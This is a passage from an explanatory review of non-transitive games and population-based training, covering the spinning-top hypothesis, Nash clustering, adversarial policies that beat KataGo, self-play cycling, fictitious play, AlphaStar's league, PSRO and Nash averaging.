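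Nobody would play these strategies, because they involve signalling for most of the game and then losing on purpose whenever the table requires it. The same construction can also produce a perfectly ordered table, so the theorem proves that long cycles exist, but not how common they are or at what skill level they occur. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish the spinning-top shape.

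They did look for the narrowing in tic-tac-toe, by recomputing the theorem's bound for players who search a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycle length fell rapidly as players searched further ahead. This calculation doesn't require a sample of agents, but it gives only a minimum length, so longer cycles may exist among the better players.

### Nash clustering

To measure the shape, one needs a way to sort agents into levels. The ideal would be a set of layers in which every agent beats everyone in the layers below, so that all the cycles stay inside a layer. The four agents can't be split like this, because one cycle runs through all of them. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser method, Nash clustering:

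1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game among all the agents. (If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads its probability most evenly.)
2. Put every agent that the equilibrium uses with positive probability into the first cluster.
3. Remove those agents and repeat with the rest until none remain.

The equilibrium for the four agents is to play A, B and C a third of the time each. Against this mixture, A, B and C each win half their games. D wins 90 per cent of its games against A but only 10 per cent against B and C, an average of 37 per cent, so D is not part of the equilibrium. The first cluster is A, B and C, and the second is D alone.

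Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if each side can choose the best mixture of members from its cluster, the side with the earlier cluster never does worse than the other. Here the side with the first cluster can choose B or C, which beat D nine times in ten. An individual member of an earlier cluster can still lose to a member of a later one, as A does to D.

The size of a cluster measures how cyclic the game is at that level. In a transitive game without ties, every cluster contains a single agent. But an agent alone in its cluster can still belong to a cycle, as D does with A and B. The paper also counts the three-agent cycles that include each agent. A and B are in two of these, and C and D are in one each.

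### Nine real games

Czarnecki and colleagues applied these measures to nine real games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For the eight board games, they built 2,000 agents from standard search algorithms. The agents differed in how far they searched and in the random seed that settled their remaining choices. Almost half searched for ways to lose. Each pair played twice, with each agent moving first once. Removing agents with identical results left about 1,000 per game.

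In all nine games, the clusters were largest among agents of medium strength and smaller among weaker and stronger ones. In 3×3 Go, even the strongest agents were in clusters of more than one agent, so there were cycles at the top too.

In Blotto with 10 troops and 5 zones, the clusters instead kept growing as strength increased. A good split such as (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) is equally good in any of its 120 orders, so strong play means mixing over all of them. The disc game, which is cyclic throughout, also lacked the spinning-top shape, and Kuhn poker resembled Blotto. Czarnecki and colleagues regard such games as tools for theorists that few people would play for enjoyment. However, Kuhn poker is a simplified version of a very popular game, and they did not test a larger version. They also did not test chess or full-sized Go. They fitted a bell-like curve to each plot but left it to future work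 to score numerically how well a game matches the hypothesis.

### Could the choice of agents create the shape?

Czarnecki and colleagues raise this problem themselves for StarCraft II. Their data came from 900 agents that DeepMind produced while training its AlphaStar system. The plot shows both halves of the top, although one would expect only the upper half because none of these agents was trained to lose. The lower half appears because AlphaStar's training built new agents to beat the older ones, while the older ones never learned to defend against the new. The earliest agents therefore lose to almost everyone, as agents designed to lose would. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that the shape describes AlphaStar's agents and not necessarily StarCraft II.

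In the board-game samples, the measured width also depends on how the agents were generated and filtered. Agents that search for ways to lose help fill the lower half. At the upper end, when a search reaches the end of the game, the random seed no longer affects the choice of move, so the best agents in a tiny game tend to play alike, and removing duplicates reduces their number further. Some of this reflects the game itself, which may have few distinct ways to play perfectly.

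A random game in the paper's appendix shows how far crowding alone can go. The advantage of agent i over agent j is

Sᵢ − Sⱼ + ½(Wᵢⱼ − Wⱼᵢ),

where S is an agent's skill and W is a random effect specific to the pairing, both drawn from bell curves. The random effects are equally large at every level of skill, so style matters as much to experts as to novices. The spinning top appears anyway, because most agents have middling skill and so have more near-equals with whom to form cycles. Ten agents make 120 groups of three, while 20 agents make 1,140. If coin flips decided every pairing, about 30 of the first set and 285 of the second would be cycles.

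Whether crowding counts against the hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis claims. If it is about how many strategies at each level belong to cycles, crowding may be part of the explanation, since most possible strategies in a game are probably mediocre. The paper's one example without sampling, a small artificial game with 161 strategies, has roughly the shape the hypothesis predicts. But if the claim is that style matters less between two experts than between two average players, a crowded middle can produce the same plot even if the claim is false. This second claim is the one that matters for training and ranking strong agents, and cluster sizes alone can't show whether it is true.

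### Evidence from chess, xiangqi and Pokémon

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They used over a billion online games from the Lichess and FICS servers, grouped the players into narrow bands of Elo rating, and treated each band as one agent. Both the Nash clusters and the three-way cycles peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined. They suggest that players get stuck at these ratings because they meet so many counter-strategies there.

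Most players also have ratings in that range, so crowding is again a possible explanation. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts. Elo predictions never form a cycle, so the sparsely populated extremes would look more transitive even if they were not. Each band also averages over many people, which hides any cycle among individuals with the same rating.

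Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found a similar shape in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from far less data, just over 10,000 human games. They used the same bands and the same Elo predictions for missing results. They also trained an agent by self-play and compared three saved snapshots of it, with at least 100 games per pair. The first beat the second in 62 per cent of games, the second beat the third in 54 per cent, and the third beat the first in 63 per cent. A fair coin gives 54 or more heads in 100 tosses about a quarter of the time, so the evidence for the middle link of this cycle is weak.

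The evidence for a cycle among trained agents is stronger in Pokémon. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, trained agents to battle with fixed teams of creatures and played 100 games between each pair of agents. Three training methods formed a cycle when every agent used the same single team:

- Fictitious play, which trains an agent against a random selection of its own past versions, beat the same method started from a network that imitates human players, by 83 to 17.
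- The version that started from human play beat double oracle, which chooses past versions according to an equilibrium, by 83 to 17.
- Double oracle beat plain fictitious play by 62 to 38.

None of these margins is likely to be luck, but each method has only one agent, and another training run might give a different result.

Angliss and colleagues note that the results become more transitive when the agents train and play with more teams. Their published tables, which cover 11 agents, make it possible to count every three-way cycle:

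| Number of teams | Three-way cycles (out of 165 possible) | Fictitious play against the version started from human play | That version against double oracle | Double oracle against fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 83–17 | 83–17 | 62–38 |
| 3 | 0 | 38–62 | 82–18 | 47–53 |
| 10 | 3 | 29–71 | 81–19 | 36–64 |

Five of the seven cycles with one team depend on double oracle's win over fictitious play. All three cycles with ten teams depend on a result of 51–49 or 52–48, so they may be due to chance.

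This trend does not fit neatly with the spinning top. The one-team agents are the best at playing their own team, and with that team they beat agents trained on 30 teams by 92 to 8, yet they have the most cycles. They may still be in the wide middle of the top, since Angliss and colleagues could train an opponent that beat the best of them almost every time. The number of teams also changes the game, so the comparison does not isolate skill.

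### A weak Go program that beats a superhuman one

Go is a harder test of whether cycles disappear at the highest level of play, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

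The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of its search through possible continuations) per move. By the paper's estimate, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at this setting. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public server it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at a slight disadvantage against humans because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better prediction would have helped much. The result is a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

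Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack, but "cyclic" refers to a loop of stones on the board, not a cycle of strategies. The adversary lures KataGo into building a chain of stones that loops round and joins itself, then slowly surrounds the chain and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A human could easily save the stones. One author, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

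Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The result clearly contradicts any version of that claim in which a sufficiently strong agent beats all weak ones. Nash clustering of the adversary, KataGo and an amateur would put all three in one cluster, even though they differ vastly in ordinary strength.

Weaker forms of the hypothesis are still consistent with this result. No strategy beats perfect play, so the top must be narrow at its tip, though KataGo has evidently not reached it. There may also be few cycles among strong programs that all learned by self-play, which this experiment did not test. Czarnecki and colleagues had already warned that training can find very weak strategies that beat a strong agent. But an agent's record against ordinary opponents does not show how close it is to the tip, and someone who wants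 to exploit it can search for strategies those opponents would not use.

### Have defences closed the gap?

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that by May 2023 the new network, playing without search, won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a defended network, which raised its win rate to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits.

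Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way. New attackers beat all of them:

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
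|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 ("gift" attack) | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack uses a different trick. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. More search helps KataGo against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with a 65 per cent win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when the network searched with 65,536 visits. The rows do not measure progress over time, because each defender faced a different attacker.

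The nine rounds did not form a cycle. With a little search, each defender generally beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers could beat earlier defenders. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes fewer resources than finding a new attack. However, each new attack was a variation that the defender had not learned to recognise, though humans found it no harder to handle.

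In ordinary play, KataGo remains ahead of the best humans. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played it three times with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026) and won the next two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that humans can now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the program nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is anecdotal, but it matches what the expert on Wang's team did by hand. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it is unclear how often a new attacker would beat the current one.

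The cause is also uncertain. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's type of network evaluates groups of stones locally and fails on large loops, but the vision transformer has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots, because the copies share them.

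## Why does self-play cycle, and what does a population of opponents change?

Self-play suits transitive games. If the advantage of agent v over agent w is f(v) − f(w), training v can change only f(v), so whatever helps v most against one opponent also helps it most against every other. In principle, v could therefore train against any opponent, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, under Elo's model, an agent learns very little from a much weaker one. If an agent already wins 99 per cent of the time, a small gain in strength raises its chance of winning about 25 times less than it would against an equal opponent. Self-play always provides an equal opponent, and it has worked very well in chess and Go.

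When the most useful change to an agent depends on its opponent, the agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another.

### Self-play on the disc game

In the disc game, the advantage of point v over point w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Suppose the current agent is at w. Its successor starts from the same point and takes one step in the direction that raises its advantage over w fastest. That direction is the gradient with respect to v, which is (w₂, −w₁). It depends only on the opponent's position. (In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) derive the disc game by looking for coordinates with exactly this property.) With a step size of η, the new agent is at

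v = (w₁ + ηw₂, w₂ − ηw₁).

The new agent's advantage over the old one is η(w₁² + w₂²), which is always positive, so every generation beats the one before. But the step is at right angles to the line from the centre to w, so it turns the agent clockwise round the centre by an angle whose tangent is η. With a step size of η = 0.1, that angle is 5.7 degrees per generation.

The step also moves the agent outwards by about 0.5 per cent. To keep the example simple, suppose that the agents start on the edge of the disc and that training pulls each new one back to the edge, which leaves its angle unchanged. After n generations, the agent's advantage over generation 0 is proportional to the sine of 5.7n degrees. If advantages are log-odds and the disc has a radius of 1.59, as in the earlier example, every generation beats its predecessor 56 per cent of the time. The results against generation 0 are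 very different:

| Generation | Degrees turned | Chance of beating generation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 56% |
| 16 | 91.4 | 93% |
| 31 | 177.0 | 53% |
| 32 | 182.7 | 47% |
| 47 | 268.4 | 7% |
| 63 | 359.8 | 50% |

Generation 32 is the first to lose to generation 0, and generation 63 is almost back at the starting point. Smaller steps only delay the cycle. With a step size of 0.01, generation 315 is the first to lose to generation 0.

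A researcher who rated each agent only on its games against its predecessor would miss the cycle. Each generation would appear to gain 44 Elo points, for a total of about 2,750 over a full lap, even though the agent ends where it began. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that in the disc game, the error in this total is twice the area enclosed by the agent's path. A straight path encloses no area, so its total is correct, but a full lap encloses the whole disc.

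The equilibrium of this game is the centre of the disc, where an agent draws with every opponent. Self-play never moves the agent towards the centre. Each step takes it slightly outward, so it would spiral further and further out if the disc had no edge.

### Fictitious play: all past agents equally

The simplest remedy is to keep every past agent and train against all of them with equal probability. This is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951.

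On the disc, training against a mixture of opponents is the same as training against a single opponent at their average position. If each new agent is a full best response to the average of the past agents, it sits on the edge. Its position, drawn as an arrow from the centre, has length r, the radius of the disc, and is at right angles to the sum of the past agents' arrows. By Pythagoras's theorem, each new agent adds r² to the squared length of the sum, so after n agents the sum has length r√n and the average is r/√n from the centre. With 100 agents, the average is a tenth of the way to the edge, so the most any opponent can gain against the mixture is a tenth of what it could gain against a single agent on the edge.

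The newest agent keeps moving round the edge in ever smaller turns, and only the mixture of all the agents approaches the equilibrium. Under fictitious play, the mixture is guaranteed to converge in any two-player zero-sum game, but that guarantee does not apply to the last agent used alone.

### Prioritised fictitious play: harder opponents more often

Fictitious play wastes many games on old agents that the learner beats almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced prioritised fictitious play for AlphaStar. If agent i beats agent j with probability pᵢⱼ, then i meets j with probability

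f(pᵢⱼ) / Σₖ f(pᵢₖ),

where the sum runs over all the available opponents and f is a weighting function. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^m, which favours opponents that beat the learner. A larger m concentrates more of the games on the hardest ones. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. AlphaStar uses it for agents that are struggling, since an agent may learn little from losing every game.

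In the four-agent example, B wins 10 per cent of its games against A and 90 per cent against C and D. If B is the learner, the rules choose its opponents as follows:

| Rule | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f(x) = 1 − x | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| f(x) = (1 − x)² | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| f(x) = x(1 − x) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last rule does not favour any opponent here because all three pairings are equally one-sided. If a clone of B joined the pool, B would play that clone in 48 per cent of its games.

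The default weighting matters most when a rare opponent has found a serious weakness. Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against each of 99 opponents and always loses to one more. Under fictitious play, it meets that last opponent in 1 per cent of its games, so the losses have little effect on its average result. Under the (1 − x)² weighting, it meets that opponent in just over half of its games. According to Vinyals and colleagues, fictitious play maximises the average result, while the prioritised version approximately maximises the worst one.

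### AlphaStar's league

Choosing among past agents can't expose a weakness that none of them exploits. AlphaStar's league therefore includes agents whose job is to find such weaknesses. For each of StarCraft II's three playable races, it trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters:

| Type | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the starting network |
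|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, prioritised; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions when the current ones are too strong | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past players, prioritised | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

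The starting network imitates human players. Resetting an exploiter to this network lets it look for a new weakness instead of refining its attack on the last one. Exploiters needn't be good all-round players, because their frozen copies stay in the league and the main agents have to learn to beat them.

After 44 days of training, the main agents rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players on the game's official server. Those games were anonymous, so the ratings don't show how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could study it and play it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three agents in which each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. So StarCraft II has cycles, but the main agents mostly avoided them during training, and later main agents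 consistently beat earlier ones.

To find out which parts of the league mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map with one race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, using only main agents. The table gives each agent's Elo rating against a fixed set of test opponents and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
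|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone came within 21 Elo points of the best rule, which would have a 53 per cent chance of beating it. It finished 376 points ahead of fictitious play, which used much of the same training budget on weaker opponents. But self-play agents forgot how to beat some earlier strategies, and there was usually a past version that beat the current one more often than not. This forgetting barely affects an Elo rating measured against a fixed set of opponents. Mixing self-play with fictitious play kept the speed of self-play and removed most of the forgetting.

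The exploiters had a larger effect on strength. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Human data mattered more than either type of exploiter, as the agent's rating was 149 without it.

### Measuring progress when no agent is best

Elo measures one agent at a time, but the product of these methods is a population. Balduzzi and colleagues propose to compare two populations by letting each side choose its best mixture. In this meta-game, one player picks an agent from population P and the other picks one from population Q. If p and q are the equilibrium mixtures, the relative population performance of P against Q is

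v(P, Q) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j),

where φ(i, j) is the advantage of agent i over agent j. If there are several equilibria, they all give the same value.

In the four-agent example, a population of B and C wins 70 per cent of games on average across its four pairings with A and D. But C beats both A and D nine times in ten, so at equilibrium the first population plays only C and wins 90 per cent of games, an advantage of 0.4 over an even score. If A and C instead face B and D, neither side has a single best agent, because A beats B but loses to D, while C beats D but loses to B. At equilibrium each side plays its two agents equally often, and the result is even.

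In a transitive game, the measure compares the best agent on each side. In any game, a population can't do worse after gaining a member, because its mixture can exclude the new member. This provides a direction of progress even where individual agents only cycle.

Vinyals and colleagues used the measure to compare leagues, on a scale where 50 per cent is an even result. The league of main agents alone scored 6 per cent. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35 per cent, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 62 per cent. The leagues differ much more on this measure than in their Elo ratings, because a league loses score for any weakness that an opposing mixture can exploit.

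The measure doesn't account for strategies that neither population contains, or for how well a population exploits weak opponents. For example, three agents spaced evenly on a small circle in the disc game draw with three on a large circle, because both sets can mix to the equilibrium at the centre. But the set on the large circle wins more often against an opponent that always plays the same way.

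### PSRO: responding to an equilibrium

The league's opponent shares, such as 35 per cent self-play, are choices its designers made by hand. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, calculate the opponent mixture from the results so far. Lanctot and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, building on an older algorithm called double oracle. It repeats four steps:

1. Play the agents in the population against one another and record the results as a meta-game.
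2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

The "oracle" is whatever produces the new agent in step 3, usually reinforcement learning. In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent so far, and PSRO reduces to self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is paper alone, so the next addition is scissors. Self-play would then go back to rock, but the PSRO equilibrium is now an equal mixture of all three. No strategy beats that mixture on average, so the process stops.

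With exact best responses, PSRO always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy first. It is also slow, because each agent must finish training before the next can start.

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) speeds up PSRO by training several agents at once in a hierarchy. The lowest trains against the equilibrium of the finished agents, and each of the others trains against the equilibrium of everything below it, including agents that are still learning. When the lowest stops improving, the method freezes it and starts a new agent at the top. The higher agents get a head start, but each one still finishes its training against a fixed mixture, which preserves PSRO's convergence guarantee. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, the pipeline reached a given level of exploitability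 (the average gain available to opponents who respond perfectly) almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, it won 71 per cent of its games against the existing programs.

Later researchers have replaced the Nash equilibrium in step 2 with other solutions, including α-Rank.

### Should agents train on their strengths or their weaknesses?

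PSRO stops once the population can be mixed to form an equilibrium of the whole game. On the disc, three agents evenly spaced round the centre are enough, even if all three are close to it. That is fine if the aim is to be hard to exploit, but Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that covers all the useful ways to play, so they proposed a variant called rectified Nash response. Each agent with a nonzero probability in the equilibrium becomes the starting point for a new one, which trains only against the agents that the original agent beats or ties, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities.

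It may seem odd to ignore the opponents an agent loses to, but the disc game shows the reason. Place agent X at 0 degrees, Y at 120 and Z at 240, all at the same distance from the centre, so that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The best direction for any learner is the opponent's position turned clockwise by a quarter turn:

- If X trains against Y, which it beats, it moves towards 30 degrees, which is mostly outwards.
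- If X trains against Z, which beats it, it moves towards 150 degrees, which is mostly inwards.

Suppose each of the three agents wins 90 per cent of its games against the next. If each takes a step of size 0.1 against the agent it beats, the area of the triangle they form grows by 18 per cent and the win rate rises to 93 per cent. If each instead steps against the agent it loses to, the area shrinks by 16 per cent and the win rate falls to 86 per cent. After 20 steps of this second kind, the win rate is only 52 per cent and the three agents are nearly identical.

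Balduzzi and colleagues regard this shrinkage as a loss because the population covers fewer behaviours. But the agents are also moving towards the equilibrium, where nobody can exploit them. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the goal is a varied population or an agent that can't be exploited. Prioritised fictitious play does the opposite of rectified Nash response and concentrates on opponents that beat the learner. AlphaStar can train this way because its exploiters and human data supply variety.

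Balduzzi and colleagues tested four methods on two resource-allocation games: Colonel Blotto with 10 coins and three areas, and Differentiable Lotto, in which each agent places servers on a plane to attract nine customers. Each method could train the same number of new agents, and the researchers compared the results by relative population performance. In both games, rectified Nash response came first and self-play came last. PSRO came in between, and did about as well whether it responded to the ordinary equilibrium or to all past agents equally.

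The comparison put self-play at a disadvantage because it included only self-play's final agent. In Blotto, an agent is a single fixed split of the coins, so a population that contains the right counter beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues also ran the comparison with all the agents that self-play had produced during training. Self-play still came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed both ordinary PSRO and the equal-weights version. Much of the benefit in Blotto therefore came from keeping the old agents, regardless of how the method chose training opponents.

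### Where rectified Nash response fails

McAleer and colleagues found a game with just four strategies in which rectified Nash response never reaches the equilibrium. It is rock-paper-scissors with an extra strategy that beats the other three by a smaller amount. The table gives the payoff to the row player:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
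| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Extra** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The equilibrium is to play the extra strategy every time. With exact best responses, the methods behave as follows when they start with rock:

| Method | Strategies in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Rock, paper, scissors, rock, … | Cycles forever |
| Fictitious play | Rock, paper, paper, extra, extra, … | Finds the equilibrium |
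| PSRO | Rock, paper, scissors, extra | Finds the equilibrium |
| Rectified Nash response | Rock, paper, scissors | Stops too early |

Self-play misses the extra strategy because there is always another strategy that gains 1 against the current agent, and the extra strategy gains only 0.4. PSRO finds it because rock, paper and scissors each average zero against an equal mixture of the three, so the extra strategy's 0.4 is the best available. Under the rectified rule, rock trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock averages 0.5 against that mixture, so it remains the best response. The same is true of paper and scissors against their own mixtures, so the method adds no new strategy. It would miss any extra strategy that gained less than 0.5.

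McAleer and colleagues also tested the methods on random games with 60 strategies, where rectified Nash response rarely converged, and on Leduc poker, where it never reached low exploitability. These results don't contradict those from Blotto and Lotto, because the two teams measured different things. Relative population performance compares only the strategies that two methods have found, while exploitability also accounts for strategies that neither has found. In the four-strategy game, a population of rock, paper and scissors would draw with any other mixture of those three but lose to the fourth strategy.

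### How large must the population be?

Fictitious play and PSRO keep every agent, so they need more and more memory and compute. Czarnecki and colleagues asked how many agents an algorithm needs to keep. They begin with an idealised layered game, in which every strategy beats all those in lower layers, and the layers widen and then narrow as in the spinning top. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of agents and, in each round, replaces one with a new agent that beats the whole current population.

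Training each new agent to beat every member of the population provably converges if the population is at least as large as the strongest layer it has reached. If the population has not yet climbed past the widest layer, it must be at least as large as that layer. When a population contains an entire layer, a new agent that beats every member must come from a higher layer.

The four-strategy game is a layered game, with the extra strategy on top and the other three below, so a population of three is always enough. Self-play, which uses a population of one, can cycle forever. The theorem also implies that the required population size falls as the agents improve beyond the widest layer. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this is why a good starting point, such as a network that imitates human players, can reduce the need for a complicated training scheme. That fits the large effect of human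 data on AlphaStar, although human data also helps an agent discover strategies it would rarely find by chance.

Real games rarely divide into such neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues prove a second result for Nash clusters. The first cluster is the set of agents that a Nash equilibrium uses, and each later, weaker cluster is found the same way after removing the earlier ones. If the population contains a full cluster, any new agent that beats every member belongs to a stronger cluster. It can't be in the same cluster, because it would have to beat itself. It can't be in a weaker one either, because it would have been available when the cluster's equilibrium was computed, and no available agent can beat every agent that an equilibrium uses.

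Both theorems require the new agent to beat every member of the population, not just win on average, and most training doesn't achieve this. There is also no practical way to find the size of the widest layer without working through the entire game.

Czarnecki and colleagues then tested the effect of population size, using the same samples of roughly 1,000 agents in which they had looked for the spinning-top shape. They started each population with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. If several agents qualified, they chose the weakest, to avoid making the task too easy. In the real games, small populations always cycled. Larger ones became stronger before they started to cycle, and above a critical size nearly all of them reached the best agents. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling, because there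 is no higher layer to climb to. In a purely transitive game, a population of one was enough to reach the best agent.

The critical sizes apply only to these samples. A full game has far more strategies, and a learning algorithm may find counters that the samples lack. The experiment supports the idea of a threshold, but researchers can't use it to decide how many agents to keep when training on StarCraft II.

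### Is the extra machinery worth the cost?

A league requires training more agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaStar's three agent types significantly increase the computation required. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce the league with fewer resources, reports that one training period for the exploiters took more than 10 days. Its developers instead used exploiters designed to keep giving the main agent opponents of comparable strength.

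More elaborate rules for choosing opponents don't always produce stronger agents. In Pokémon experiments, Angliss and colleagues compared double oracle, which chooses opponents by an equilibrium, with fictitious play, which chooses past versions at random. They trained one agent per method, and double oracle beat fictitious play with a single team but lost to it with three teams and with ten.

Some recent systems combine several sources of opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a small league of strong past versions, a separate pool of older versions, and a set of deliberately flawed players that bet too aggressively or too cautiously. The agent is meant to exploit mistakes as well as avoid them. Its training includes the older versions and flawed players because an opponent close to equilibrium makes few mistakes to learn from.

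## Can an equilibrium rank the agents?

PSRO uses an equilibrium of the meta-game to choose training opponents. The same equilibrium can also rank the agents if we score each one by its results against the equilibrium mixture instead of its average result against the whole field. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed this method, called Nash averaging, in 2018. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* that the idea arose earlier in voting theory, where it is known as the maximal lottery.

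### How Nash averaging works

The method has four steps:

1. Convert each win rate into log-odds.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum meta-game, in which the payoff is the log-odds that the first player's agent wins.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one with maximum entropy, which spreads its weight as evenly as possible.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

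If the equilibrium gives agent j the weight qⱼ, then agent i's score is

nᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ).

In a game where both players have the same options, no agent can score above 0 against an equilibrium mixture, and every agent with a positive weight in the mixture scores exactly 0.

In the four-agent example, each win is worth 2.20 in log-odds. The equilibrium is the same as in Nash clustering, with a probability of one third each on A, B and C. Against this mixture, A gains 2.20 from B, loses 2.20 to C and breaks even with itself, so it scores 0, as do B and C. D gains 2.20 from A but loses 2.20 to both B and C, so it scores −2.20/3 = −0.73. A, B and C therefore tie for first, with D below them.

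The weights are equal here only because all the wins are equally large. Marris and colleagues give an uneven version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper beats rock 80 per cent of the time, scissors beats paper 70 per cent of the time and rock always beats scissors. The payoffs are win probabilities rather than log-odds, because a certain win has infinite log-odds. At equilibrium, a player chooses rock 20 per cent of the time, paper 50 per cent and scissors 30 per cent. Each move's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two moves, so a large weight does not indicate strength. Rock has the best average win rate but the smallest weight, and all three moves score the same against the equilibrium mixture.

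### What the theorem guarantees

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Nash averaging has three properties, which they call invariance, continuity and interpretability.

A ranking is clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of an agent gives the copy the same score as the original and leaves every other score unchanged. Researchers can then include every saved snapshot without first deciding which ones are redundant, and nobody can raise an agent's score by entering copies of an opponent it beats. If a clone of A joins the four agents, A and its clone each get a sixth of the weight, B and C keep a third each, and all the scores stay the same. Under Elo, adding the same clone put C alone in first place.

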